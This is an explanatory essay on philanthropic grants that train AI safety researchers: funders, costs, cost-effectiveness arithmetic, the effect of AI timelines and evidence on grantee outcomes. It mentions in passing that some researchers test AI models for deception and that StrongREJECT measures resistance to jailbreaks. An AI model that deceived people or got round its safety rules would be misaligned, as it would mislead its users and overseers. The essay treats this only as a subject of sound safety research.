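# Grants that train AI safety researchers: their cost-effectiveness and the risk that they speed up AI capabilities

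## What is a skill-up grant, and who gives them?

A skill-up grant funds a person to study, practise or change career, mainly to make them more capable. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, these grants mostly go to people who want to work in the field but cannot yet get a job in it. A grant might cover a physicist's living costs for a few months while they learn machine learning, or a software engineer's tuition for a master's degree. Philanthropic funders have made such grants since at least 2019, and some now run ongoing programmes with open applications.

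Skill-up grants exist because people who want to do AI safety research can need years of training before they are employable. *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the time needed at "possibly several years", though the organisation has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in under a year. The guide attributes the difficulty of getting these jobs to a shortage of managers. Employers short of managers presumably can't take on many beginners, so someone else has to pay for the beginners' training.

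### Safety work and capabilities work

AI safety work aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to limit the damage when they do not. Some researchers test existing models for dangerous abilities such as deception. Others try to explain why a model does what it does in terms a human can follow (interpretability), or look for ways to stop a system from causing harm even if it is unsafe (control). A smaller group of theorists uses mathematics and careful argument to study systems that do not exist yet. Alongside this technical work, AI governance deals with laws, standards and company policies. Safety researchers work in AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

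Capabilities work aims to make AI systems more powerful, for example by making them better at writing software or cheaper to train to a given standard. Much of it happens at companies that build frontier models, the most advanced systems of the day, and several of those companies also employ safety teams. Safety and capabilities work share many daily tasks. 80,000 Hours describes empirical safety research as heavy on programming and machine-learning engineering, and suggests that for many people the best way to test their fit is to take a job as a machine-learning engineer outside safety. A course in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, therefore prepares a student for either kind of work. A capabilities spillover occurs when a safety grant unintentionally speeds up capabilities.

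### Two kinds of grant and one kind of applicant

A skill-up grant supports someone while they learn to work in AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to early-stage projects, published a list of fictional grants, blended from real applications, to show donors what their money might buy. One was a four-month stipend of $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety. The value of such a grant lies in what the student does afterwards, since nobody expects a newcomer to settle a research question in four months.

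Another entry is $120,000 for a researcher with a machine-learning PhD to spend a year developing a new approach to interpretability. This is a direct-work grant, which funds a project mainly for its expected output, such as research or policy work. The researcher will no doubt learn something, but if the approach fails, the funder loses most of what it paid for.

A hiring-ready applicant is someone who could already get a research or engineering job at a frontier AI company or a safety organisation. 80,000 Hours collects rough tests from two frontier companies. Google DeepMind's team wrote that it would probably want to interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared its interests. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning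 library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. An engineer who has passed the second test is a fair example of a hiring-ready applicant, although an interview may not lead to an offer and the tests are some years old.

A skill-up grant can go to someone who is already "hiring-ready", since "skill-up" describes the purpose of the money rather than the person. Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, says in *Career development and transition funding* that it would consider an application from a former senior machine-learning engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study independently and look into careers in AI risk. That engineer needs little technical training, so the grant would pay for time to learn the arguments and the field.

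### What the money pays for

The money often just covers living costs. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a start-up making computational biology tools, received living expenses from Coefficient Giving to spend three to six months moving into technical safety research, along with an invitation to spend a week at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers. Alexandra Souly, then a software engineer at Microsoft, used her grant to quit, pay for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and spend a summer preparing. Grants can also cover job-hunting. Another of the funder's example applicants is a management consultant who wants three months to explore how to use their skills and apply for jobs. Unpaid internships, professional certificates, online courses and postdocs are also eligible.

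People learning the technical side need computing power, which is usually a much smaller expense. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports on the first 77 small grants from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Most paid for computing or access to commercial models, typically at a few hundred dollars each, so that people could test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes one batch, which accompanied a project course and was meant to help participants build a portfolio, which they could show to employers.

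Most of the study periods in Coefficient Giving's examples last between three months (a software engineer earning certificates in information security) and a year (a professor's sabbatical). Degrees take longer. Costs vary much more than durations. On the Long-Term Future Fund's fictional list, four months cost $7,500 for the physics student and $32,000 for a former research manager who wanted to recover from an injury and explore independent research, while a master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI cost $75,000. The costs presumably differ partly because of where people live and what they could otherwise earn.

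### Fellowships and mixed cases

Fellowships serve the same purpose, but funders pay the programme instead of the individual. A programme such as MATS selects a cohort of junior researchers, pairs them with established ones and sets a timetable. The recipient of a skill-up grant gets the money directly, writes their own plan and largely has to find their own advice. BlueDot's larger grants fall somewhere in between. Under the terms of BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, recipients send weekly updates and attend regular check-ins, and they may get introductions to people in the field. They still write their own plan, and their regular contact is a member of the funder's staff rather than a research supervisor.

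Training is harder to separate from direct work. Some grants plainly pay for training. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year "leveling up various technical skills" in order to become more useful to AI safety. But a grant can also pay for research with the stated purpose of helping someone change careers. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi to do a year of independent research in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), "to help transition from theoretical CS to AI research".

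Cases like Shimi's are common because people learn research mainly by doing it, and a finished project is also the best evidence that they can do it. A stipend for a first research project therefore funds some output and some training, whether or not the funder wants both. It counts as a skill-up grant if the funder mainly expects training. Two grantmakers could classify the same application differently, so any count of skill-up grants depends on their judgement.

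BlueDot Impact now puts more emphasis on output in its description of *Career Transition Grants*. An earlier version offered money for full-time "upskilling, exploring opportunities, building your network". The current version lists research, policy work or "another substantial output" first among the possible uses, and BlueDot wants recipients to produce something valuable even if their original path fails. Addressing a gap in skills or experience is still on the list.

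### The main funders

Much of the public evidence on grants to individuals comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which announced its closure in 2026. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263 (30%), for about $9.1 million in total and $34,600 on average. The fund believed it had made more small grants in that time than any other funder among effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their resources) and longtermists (people who give special weight to the distant future). *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants paid, worth $12.16 million, and an acceptance rate of 37.4% for a slightly longer period, January 2022 to April 2023. The two rates may differ because they cover different dates, or because some applications were still awaiting a decision when the fund made the first count.

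The fund also paid for established researchers' projects, biosecurity and events, and the average includes all of them, so none of these figures is the price of training someone. The fund started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, which housed it. EA Funds has since opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals, though its stated concern is a shortage of new organisations.

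When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety. By the time of the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers could point to several high-volume programmes elsewhere, career transition grants among them. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot run two that are open to individuals. Both cover biological risks as well as AI, and their rules differ in ways that matter to an applicant:

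| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The applicant proposes a budget | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Master's degrees and PhDs | Eligible | Generally not eligible |
| Part-time study | Possible; one past recipient studied part-time for four months | Full-time only |
| Would the person manage without the money? | Priority for people who cannot find enough funding, or only funding with significant restrictions | The money must improve the transition but need not be essential to it |
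| Location | Any country | Excludes 23 countries, among them China and India |
| Decision | Aims for six weeks | About two weeks |

Coefficient Giving accepts applicants at any career stage. It looks for people who have thought hard about global catastrophic risks (risks of disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation) and could contribute substantially to reducing them. It will consider a plan that is unlikely to work out if the applicant has reasoned about it in some detail, including how the career they hope for would reduce the risks. It has no quota and intends to fund every application above its general funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it will approve a grant. Recipients must report other income during the grant period, and the funder may adjust the grant in response.

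BlueDot Impact puts more weight on concrete recent action, such as research, writing or technical work, and will accept strong achievements from another field in place of a safety background. It is reluctant to fund degrees because it thinks that, for most people, a master's or PhD is not the most direct route into useful work, but Coefficient Giving has paid for both. Despite this difference, Coefficient Giving announced in May 2026 that the two would jointly evaluate applications to its programme for several weeks, with Coefficient Giving making the final decision.

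BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 career transition grants, or about $63,000 each, which is well above the Long-Term Future Fund's average. Requests under $20,000 go to BlueDot's Rapid Grants programme, which funds events and projects as well as learning. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports that the programme has made 1,359 awards totalling $4.3 million, or roughly $3,200 each.

### Why the grants are hard to judge

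Funders can only estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant, including whether the person would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. BlueDot Impact asks more broadly what the money would change about the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of the move, which seems closer to how careers go. Cai, who now works full-time at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that his transition would have come several months later without his grant. If he is right, the grant gained several months of work, which is useful but far less than a career. His estimate is also one recipient's guess, from a handful of cases that the funder chose to publish. Choosing the applicants most likely to succeed also tends to reduce a grant's effect, because they are often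 the ones most likely to find another way in.

People who receive skill-up grants can take their new skills to another employer. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a set of notes, Linch (2024), one of the fund's managers, believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had supported to work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Those researchers continued to work on interpretability, but at a company that also builds frontier models, and people in the field disagree about whether that is good. Other recipients may leave safety altogether. BlueDot Impact asks for a short report when a grant ends and perhaps a brief follow-up, so an engineer who learned to train models on a safety grant could join a capabilities team two years later without the funder knowing.

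## How can a funder compare training a person with paying for a project?

The Long-Term Future Fund scored skill-up grants and direct-work grants on the same scale, from −5 to +5. The manager handling an application chose a score after weighing its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was high enough. The fund's list of fictional grants puts the physics student's four-month grant and the interpretability researcher's one-year grant in the same tier, so the fund would probably have paid for both at about the same total budget. The managers conceded that the scores were imprecise except near the cut-off, because they mostly tried to judge whether a grant would clear it and did not track its exact cost-effectiveness.

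A single score does not show why a $7,500 stipend and a $120,000 project might both deserve money. A more explicit comparison needs a common unit, and a convenient one is the safety researcher-year, meaning one year of full-time safety work by one person of a stated standard, such as a competent researcher in their first permanent job.

### The two calculations

A skill-up grant makes it more likely that someone will do safety work. Its gain in researcher-years is:

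*rise in the chance of a safety career × years of safety work × quality of the work*

The rise in a person's chance of a safety career is the difference between their chance with the grant and without it. Someone who already has a 90% chance can gain 10 percentage points at most, however talented they are. Quality is relative to the standard researcher, so someone who gets half as much done scores 0.5. Someone who ends up in capabilities work scores zero here, although the true figure could be negative.

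The gain from a direct-work grant is:

*value of the output × chance that it would not have existed otherwise*

Dividing the cost of either grant by its gain gives a price per researcher-year.

Suppose a $50,000 skill-up grant raises a software engineer's chance of a safety career from 40% to 60%, and the engineer's work would be of standard quality (a weight of 1). If a safety career lasts five years, the grant adds an expected 0.2 × 5 × 1 = 1.0 researcher-year for $50,000. If it lasts two years, the grant adds only 0.4 of a researcher-year, so a full one costs $125,000.

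An experienced researcher asks for $80,000 to spend a year on a project. The researcher is better than the standard, so the year counts as 1.5 researcher-years, but there was a 30% chance that the project would have happened anyway. The grant therefore adds 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 researcher-years, at about $76,000 each. Training costs less than this per researcher-year over five years but more over two, and the two grants break even at about 3.3 years.

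That break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the invented example | Years of safety work at which training draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| The grant raises the chance by 10 points instead of 20 | 6.6 |
| The grant raises the chance by 30 points | 2.2 |
| The recruit's work is half as good as the standard | 6.6 |
| The project had a 60% chance of happening anyway | 1.9 |

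A funder probably cannot tell a rise of 10 points from one of 30 for a single applicant. The calculation is more useful for finding out what a funder must believe to prefer one grant than for ranking two closely matched applications.

### What the example leaves out

The $50,000 covers only the training, and later employers pay the engineer's salary. If the salary is $100,000 a year, the one researcher-year gained over five years costs those employers another $100,000. The total is then $150,000, about twice the cost of the project. Training remains more expensive however long the engineer's career, because a year's salary alone is more than the project's cost per researcher-year.

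Whether a funder should count the salary depends on who pays it. A nonprofit that relies on the same few donors could have spent the money on other safety work, but a university probably would not have. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gives roughly this reason for liking a programme that pays academics small stipends to move into AI safety law. Universities already cover most of their pay, and about a year of support might produce a permanent professor. Mowshowitz is a writer who has recommended grants three times for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field. He also rates one research fellowship above many of its rivals because it starts with fairly senior people, most of whom then find positions that need no further support.

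A newly trained person may also take a job that another applicant would have filled. If an organisation has one vacancy and two adequate candidates, training a third adds only the difference between the work of the person it hires and that of the person it would otherwise have hired.

Many grants probably affect when someone enters the field more than whether they do. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, collected accounts from people whose work she considers valuable. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, had received one of its career development grants and done a fellowship. He thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that the grant and fellowship made him useful much sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that Oxford friends who already took AI safety seriously had sped her up by about six months,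 which led her to a summer fellowship. Suppose the invented $50,000 grant only helps someone who would have entered the field anyway to start six months earlier. It gains half a researcher-year, at a cost of $100,000 per researcher-year, almost regardless of how long the career lasts. If each candidate would do only two years of useful work, speeding up someone who is coming anyway costs less per researcher-year ($100,000) than adding 20 percentage points to the chances that a wavering person enters ($125,000).

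Research careers also vary more than an average shows. If nine recruits in ten do work worth 0.2 of the standard and the tenth does work worth 8.2, the average is still 1.0. But each grant then has only a 2% chance of gaining an exceptional researcher (20 percentage points times one in ten), and a funder who makes 20 such grants, at a total cost of $1 million, has about a two-in-three chance of gaining none. The experienced researcher's project is less risky because the funder can look at earlier work.

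Grantmakers seem to look for exceptional cases. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers could still count signs of unusual talent, or of a "notably successful early-career investment", in favour of a recent graduate whose proposed research they did not find compelling. Marius Hobbhahn may be an example of such an investment. The fund paid him to do safety research alongside his PhD in 2022, and he went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Hobbhahn says that having a grant eased his worries about money and a stable career, and that he was encouraged that someone would bet on him. He is even more definite about MATS, the fellowship he did next, and says Apollo would not exist without it. If a funder credited its own grant with the whole organisation, it would be counting a result that several others had also paid for.

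The calculation leaves out the value of what the person would otherwise have done. One reader, commenting on Bergal's essay, objected that people with long experience in public health or in feeding the homeless feel pressed to work on AI regardless of their skills. Another replied that they knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes are weak evidence about everyone else who moved. The omission is probably minor for a software engineer at an ordinary company, but for someone who already does a lot of good, the value of the work they give up could outweigh the gain.

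### The multiplier argument

Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and she thinks this work is massively underrated. Her argument starts with what she calls the naive case. You can spend a little time on direct work, or use the same time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. If you succeed, the field gains another career and you nearly double your lifetime impact.

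Bergal says this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you are. The naive case in effect assumes that the person's chances rise by 100 percentage points, that they then do decades of work as good as yours, and that persuading them costs almost nothing. A skill-up grant raises the person's chances by less and costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a funder cannot simply apply the factor of two.

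Most of her evidence concerns persuasion. In 2020 and 2023 her team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 60% listed, unprompted, a programme or organisation that the team was funding as one of their four most important influences. They named university groups most often (25%), then 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations under study, and that respondents may have thought of the funder's grantees because the funder ran the survey. She also notes that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022.

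The survey suggests that deliberate efforts can change careers, but it is weaker evidence for grants to individuals. The team mostly asked people who had already made the change or were well on the way, so the answers don't show how many others went to the same groups and conferences and then did something else. Money for private study is also hard to find among the influences respondents listed. MATS, then a new programme, was on 2% of lists, as were Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamps. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, was on 4%, but the results do not separate its grants from its other activities. Bergal's list of what would be good to do now includes retreats for students, workshops for policymakers, events for newcomers and better writing and video, but not stipends for individual study.

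She says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with the direct work a person gives up to do it, so she offers her own judgement. She believes that many of the marginal hires at large safety organisations could found a capacity-building organisation, or join one early, and would achieve more by doing so. When she joined in 2021, she divided her time between technical grants and capacity building. She later moved entirely to capacity building, partly because it seemed several times more valuable, perhaps ten times, though she adds that technical opportunities look significantly better now. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more guarded when she asked him. He thought that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many of the hires could.

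The simple formula misses that the multiplier can compound when a trainee goes on to help train others. Ryan Kidd took an introductory course, failed to get two positions he applied for, and joined the pilot of MATS. During a later phase he sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme. He was then invited to help run it, and has co-led it since late 2022. If his influence on later cohorts counts, the years he spends on safety are a poor measure of what the field gained. But funders cannot count on finding many people like him.

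### How AI timelines change the answer

Assuming that a trainee will work in the field for five years would be modest in most professions, but it is contentious in AI safety because AI systems may take over the work that a newly trained researcher would do. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called AI timelines, and short timelines reduce the return on training more than almost any other factor in the calculation.

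A funder can use an annual chance that AI makes the recruit's work redundant instead of choosing a date when it will. Suppose that the chance of this happening before the next year begins is the same every year, and that the recruit would otherwise never leave. If that chance is 20%, the expected amount of useful work is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to five years. At 30% it is 3.3 years, almost exactly the break-even point in the invented example, and at 50% it is two years. These totals assume that useful work starts immediately. If it starts a year after the grant, because the person has to study and then find a job, the totals fall to 4, 2.3 and 1 years. Training then beats the project only if the annual chance is below about 23%.

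In early 2026, a commenter on Bergal's essay used this kind of reasoning to argue that funders should already be giving less priority to beginners. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who began seriously studying AI safety in the following year would never catch up with frontier AI systems at AI research. With a two-year horizon, the price of the invented skill-up grant is $125,000, and it doubles to $250,000 if half the recruits contribute nothing. Using both adjustments may count the same worry twice, since the short time is the reason people would fail to catch up.

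The short view has some support from AI companies. The leading ones believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a 2026 statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in full. The statement also says the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict, and calls for an option to gain time for security and oversight. If governments and companies did slow down, newly trained people would have longer to be useful. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay built around a rough model, forecasts more loosely that AI might automate AI research and development within the next decade. Its author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The invented skill-up grant would cost $25,000 per researcher-year if it led to ten years of work and $125,000 if it led to two, so the choice of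 forecast can matter more than the choice of applicant.

Several people disputed the commenter's conclusion. One argued that very little of the value of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the risks and from building tools that help countries or companies coordinate. The first commenter agreed that their own argument applied much less to policy and communications, but answered that newcomers who cannot contribute to research will struggle to attract mentors and collaborators. That seems right for technical grants. A funder with short timelines would have more reason to pay a lawyer to learn about AI governance than to pay a graduate to learn interpretability from scratch.

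Bergal thinks short timelines count somewhat against work with high-school students. She says most capacity building "still looks very good" even on very short timelines, because people, including some university students, often become useful in less than a year. Starting quickly helps, but it doesn't lengthen the time that remains. With a two-year horizon and a year of preparation, the hypothetical grant adds a 20-point chance of one year of work, which is 0.2 of a researcher-year, or $250,000 per full researcher-year. To match the project, it would have to raise the person's chances by about 66 points or cost about $15,000. Some grants could cost that little, such as one covering a few months of living costs in a cheap city. A two-year master's degree would leave no time for useful work.

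Automation might also make the remaining years more productive. One commenter expected newcomers to use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge, and did not think anyone needs five years of research experience to contribute. Suppose a recruit does one researcher's work in the first year and, with AI agents, three researchers' work in the second. Those two years count as four, and the price per year of work falls to $62,500, below the project's. The sceptical commenter replied that AI could also do the job of directing AI agents, unless the person knows enough about safety to add something.

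Short timelines reduce the value of some direct work as well. A result that takes a year to produce today is worth less if an AI system could produce it in a week two years from now. The essay on automated alignment research recommends work that would help automate safety research in time: tools, benchmarks, research proposals and "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. Such work is more useful if it is finished early, and an experienced researcher can start now, whereas a beginner would need training first.

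### Paying for direct work first

Mowshowitz put talent development last when he recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, as he had done before. He saw plenty of good direct work in need of money, and he expected other funders to favour training. His main objection is that many good organisations already lack funds, so he questions training more people for them to employ. This is the same problem as the $100,000 salary, since a new researcher is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford one. He makes an exception for leaders and managers, who he thinks are scarce almost everywhere. He also discounts training because it takes time to produce results, but he treats this as a secondary concern.

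Mowshowitz was less sceptical in 2025 than a year earlier, partly because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to give away large sums. A commenter on Bergal's essay goes further, arguing that a field that expects more money should train people before it arrives, because training takes time and the field will otherwise have too few people to spend it on. The two disagree mainly about timing. A grant made today produces a researcher in about a year, so its value depends on whether anyone will have the money to employ that person then.

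Mowshowitz also objects to judging grants only by what another dollar would change. His objection applies to the 30% deducted from the invented project's value because someone else might have paid for it. If every funder makes that deduction, he argues, organisations look like better investments when they leave their best work at risk than when they protect it. He would rather funders sometimes paid for strong work that was likely to happen anyway, and rewarded people for what they had already achieved. Without the deduction, the project costs about $53,000 per researcher-year, and training needs 4.7 years to match it. A funder who accepted his argument would presumably have to treat a promising student who could find another way into the field just as generously.

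### Projects as training

Some funders and researchers think that direct work is the best training. Mowshowitz says that if he were going to fund a talent programme, he would start with AI Safety Camp, where beginners work together on a concrete project. He generally favours learning by doing, and thinks the camp can achieve far more than its cost would suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity building, but wants more of it to come from people doing direct work, because he sees capacity building and direct work as complementary. BlueDot has moved towards research and other substantial outputs in its career transition grants, which fits this view.

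A year of training can look like a poor investment if it is judged only by the work produced during it. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job in finance after his degree, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships. He thinks his work in the first had almost no impact and his work in the second, at DeepMind, wasn't particularly impactful. But the second taught him useful skills and made a safety career seem feasible.

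When a grant both trains a person and pays for a project, a funder can add the two gains together. In an invented example, a $60,000 grant pays for a beginner's first research project. The output is worth 0.4 researcher-years and had a 10% chance of existing anyway, so the grant gains 0.36 researcher-years from it. The experience also raises the beginner's chance of a safety career by 15 percentage points, somewhat less than full-time study would. Over two years the total gain is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66 researcher-years, at about $91,000 each, and over five years it is 1.11, at about $54,000 each. This grant is the cheapest of the three per researcher-year if the recruit has between about 2.9 and 4 years of useful work ahead. Over five years it costs only slightly more per researcher-year than pure training, and over two years it costs much less, though still more than the experienced researcher's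 project. A funder who does not know how long the recruit's skills will stay useful may therefore prefer it.

The advantage depends on the project being good enough for the researcher to learn from it. Nanda had research organisations around him, and Hobbhahn had a mentor at MATS who encouraged him to start Apollo. A beginner with a stipend but no supervisor may spend the year on a question that an experienced researcher would have dropped in a week, in which case the funder gets no useful research and little training.

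## What do people go on to do after a skill-up grant?

No funder appears to have published how much a skill-up grant raises someone's chance of a safety career, which is the figure that matters most when comparing training with direct work. The rise of 20 percentage points in the hypothetical $50,000 grant was an assumption. The public evidence consists of surveys of people in the field, one independent review of grantees, a few personal accounts and many alumni statistics from fellowships and courses. Most of it describes people who succeeded, and the fellowships offer much more than a stipend.

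### Surveys of people already in the field

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran the first of its two career surveys in 2020. It asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017. As a rough test, it asked them whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being blocked from the field forever. Staff combined the recommendations with their own judgement and invited 242 people, of whom 217 replied. That response rate of about 90% is very good for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, though each respondent got $200 for themselves or a charity.

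The 2023 survey was similar. Its main result was that 60% of respondents, unprompted, listed something Bergal's team was funding among their top four influences. This is fairly good evidence that these programmes mattered to people who are now in the field or close to it.

A survey of people in the field is very poor evidence about how often skill-up grants fail. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, his overview of the 2020 results, calls them "primarily data about success stories", which capture very little about people who started towards this work and then left. Suppose one funder makes 20 skill-up grants and another makes 200, and that ten recipients of each end up in the field and credit the money. Half of the first funder's grants succeeded and only 5% of the second's, but both funders would do equally well in the survey. A high response rate doesn't help, because hardly any of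 the second funder's other 190 recipients would be invited to take it.

The surveys also lag behind the influences they measure. The 2020 respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, on average, and Rose thinks most of the influences they described date from 2015 to 2018. On the one measure that allowed a comparison between people and organisations, respondents gave about 30% of the credit to individuals they had dealt with directly and 40% to organisations. If advice from the right person matters that much, a stipend alone may achieve less than the survey results for programmes suggest.

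### Follow-ups of grantees

A better method is to start with everyone who received money and find out what happened to them. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two of the fund's rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the grants. He looked for each grantee's work online and judged it against what he thought the grant could be expected to achieve. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out as follows:

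| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they account for 41% of the money. The outcomes of six others are unknown, and if all six succeeded, the success rate by number would rise to 74%. Sempere was initially inclined to count unknown outcomes as failures, but when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, although he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

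These figures are not a success rate for skill-up grants, because the 23 grants were of mixed types. The two assessments that Sempere published in full are of a community centre in Moscow and Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment. Searching the web also works much better for assessing a video-maker than a student, since someone who spends six months learning machine learning may leave no public trace even if the time was well spent. And a grant could be "as successful as expected" without leading to a career, if Sempere expected little of it.

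He observes that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better, though he gives no figures for the difference. This is a concern for skill-up grants, which go mostly to people without such experience. He suggests that people could first try a direction unpaid and get money once they have shown they can do it, but recognises that this has drawbacks, most obviously that it favours people with savings.

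Sempere wrote an assessment of each of the 23 grants but shared the full set only with some of the fund's managers. He feared that a bad public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that some of his judgements would be wrong. Keeping failures private for these reasons is humane, but it means outsiders see only the successes.

One of the fund's managers wrote in a public discussion that the fund had later commissioned some retrospective evaluation, was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. In the same discussion, a critic claimed to have found many weak grants, including some to people who needed a lot of money to change careers and some to independent researchers who had published no papers. The manager asked for a list of these grants to check against grantees' progress reports. The fund therefore had information about outcomes that its critics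 lacked, and either side could have been right about a particular grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure announcement gave no figures on what its grantees went on to do.

### First-hand accounts

Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients of its career development grants. All four went on to relevant work, but the funder chose whom to profile, so we can't infer the success rate from these cases. They are more useful as examples of how a grant can make a difference.

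Alexandra Souly, the software engineer who left Microsoft for a master's degree, later co-authored StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well AI models resist attempts to get round their safety rules. She then spent two years testing frontier models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman, who had trained as a chemical engineer, received a grant that paid for four months of part-time study and internships. During that time he wrote software to identify endangered animals and did research for Stanford's annual report on AI. He later became a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither story includes an estimate of what would have happened without the money.

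Bryce Cai estimates that without the grant his career would have been delayed by several months, which means that the grant brought his career forward rather than creating it. If the delay would have been four months and his career lasts five years, a funder that credited the grant with the whole career would overstate its effect by a factor of 15. The delay might also have been longer than Cai estimates. He had planned to work through introductory projects in AI safety, but dropped the plan when SecureBio offered him an internship, which led to his job there. He presumably assumes that a similar opening would have come up later, but it may not have.

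Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with a first grant in 2020, and a second has supported his PhD at Cambridge. He says that without the second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. If so, the grant gave him more time to work on his PhD, which has some value even if he would have had the same career anyway.

Disappointed people have less reason to write about their grants, and funders have less reason to publish what they write. Some of the best evidence of disappointment comes from MATS's 2024 survey of its research fellowship's alumni. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, had begun to doubt that they would make much difference, and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another had learned that independent research is "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and credited the fellowship's community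 with keeping them committed. Their grants may have paid for research rather than study. But both had already completed a selective fellowship with a mentor and a cohort, and a beginner on a stipend would probably find independent, grant-funded work harder.

### Alumni of fellowships and courses

Structured programmes publish many more figures, and the figures are high:

| Group | Share in safety work | Basis |
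|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 78% | 72 alumni who answered a survey in 2024 |
| MATS, alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% | Recruitment notice for summer 2026 |
| Nine fellowships | 80% | Database of more than 600 alumni |
| ARENA, sixth course | About 15% with a confirmed offer | About 27 participants, on the last day |

The 78% in the 2024 survey consists of 49% who had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and 29% who did alignment research independently. The independent researchers count as successes here, but many presumably needed further grants, so the share with a lasting place in the field was probably below 78%. Almost no respondents worked on capabilities.

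Only 46% of eligible alumni answered. The true share working in alignment was about 36% if none of the others did, and about 90% if all of them did. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. According to the accompanying analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the results should be treated as an upper bound on the fellowship's effect.

Looking alumni up avoids the bias that arises when only some of them answer a survey. Chris Clay did this across nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* and also got 80%, but he worked quickly and had no formal definition of who counted as working in AI safety. The agreement with the MATS figure is mildly reassuring, and most alumni of the selective fellowships probably do stay in the field for at least a few years.

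Clay's database also shows how often the same people attended several programmes. He found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Someone who did all of these and then got a job would count as a success in every programme's statistics, and in a funder's too if a skill-up grant had paid for the months in between. Adding up the programmes' reported successes would therefore count some people several times.

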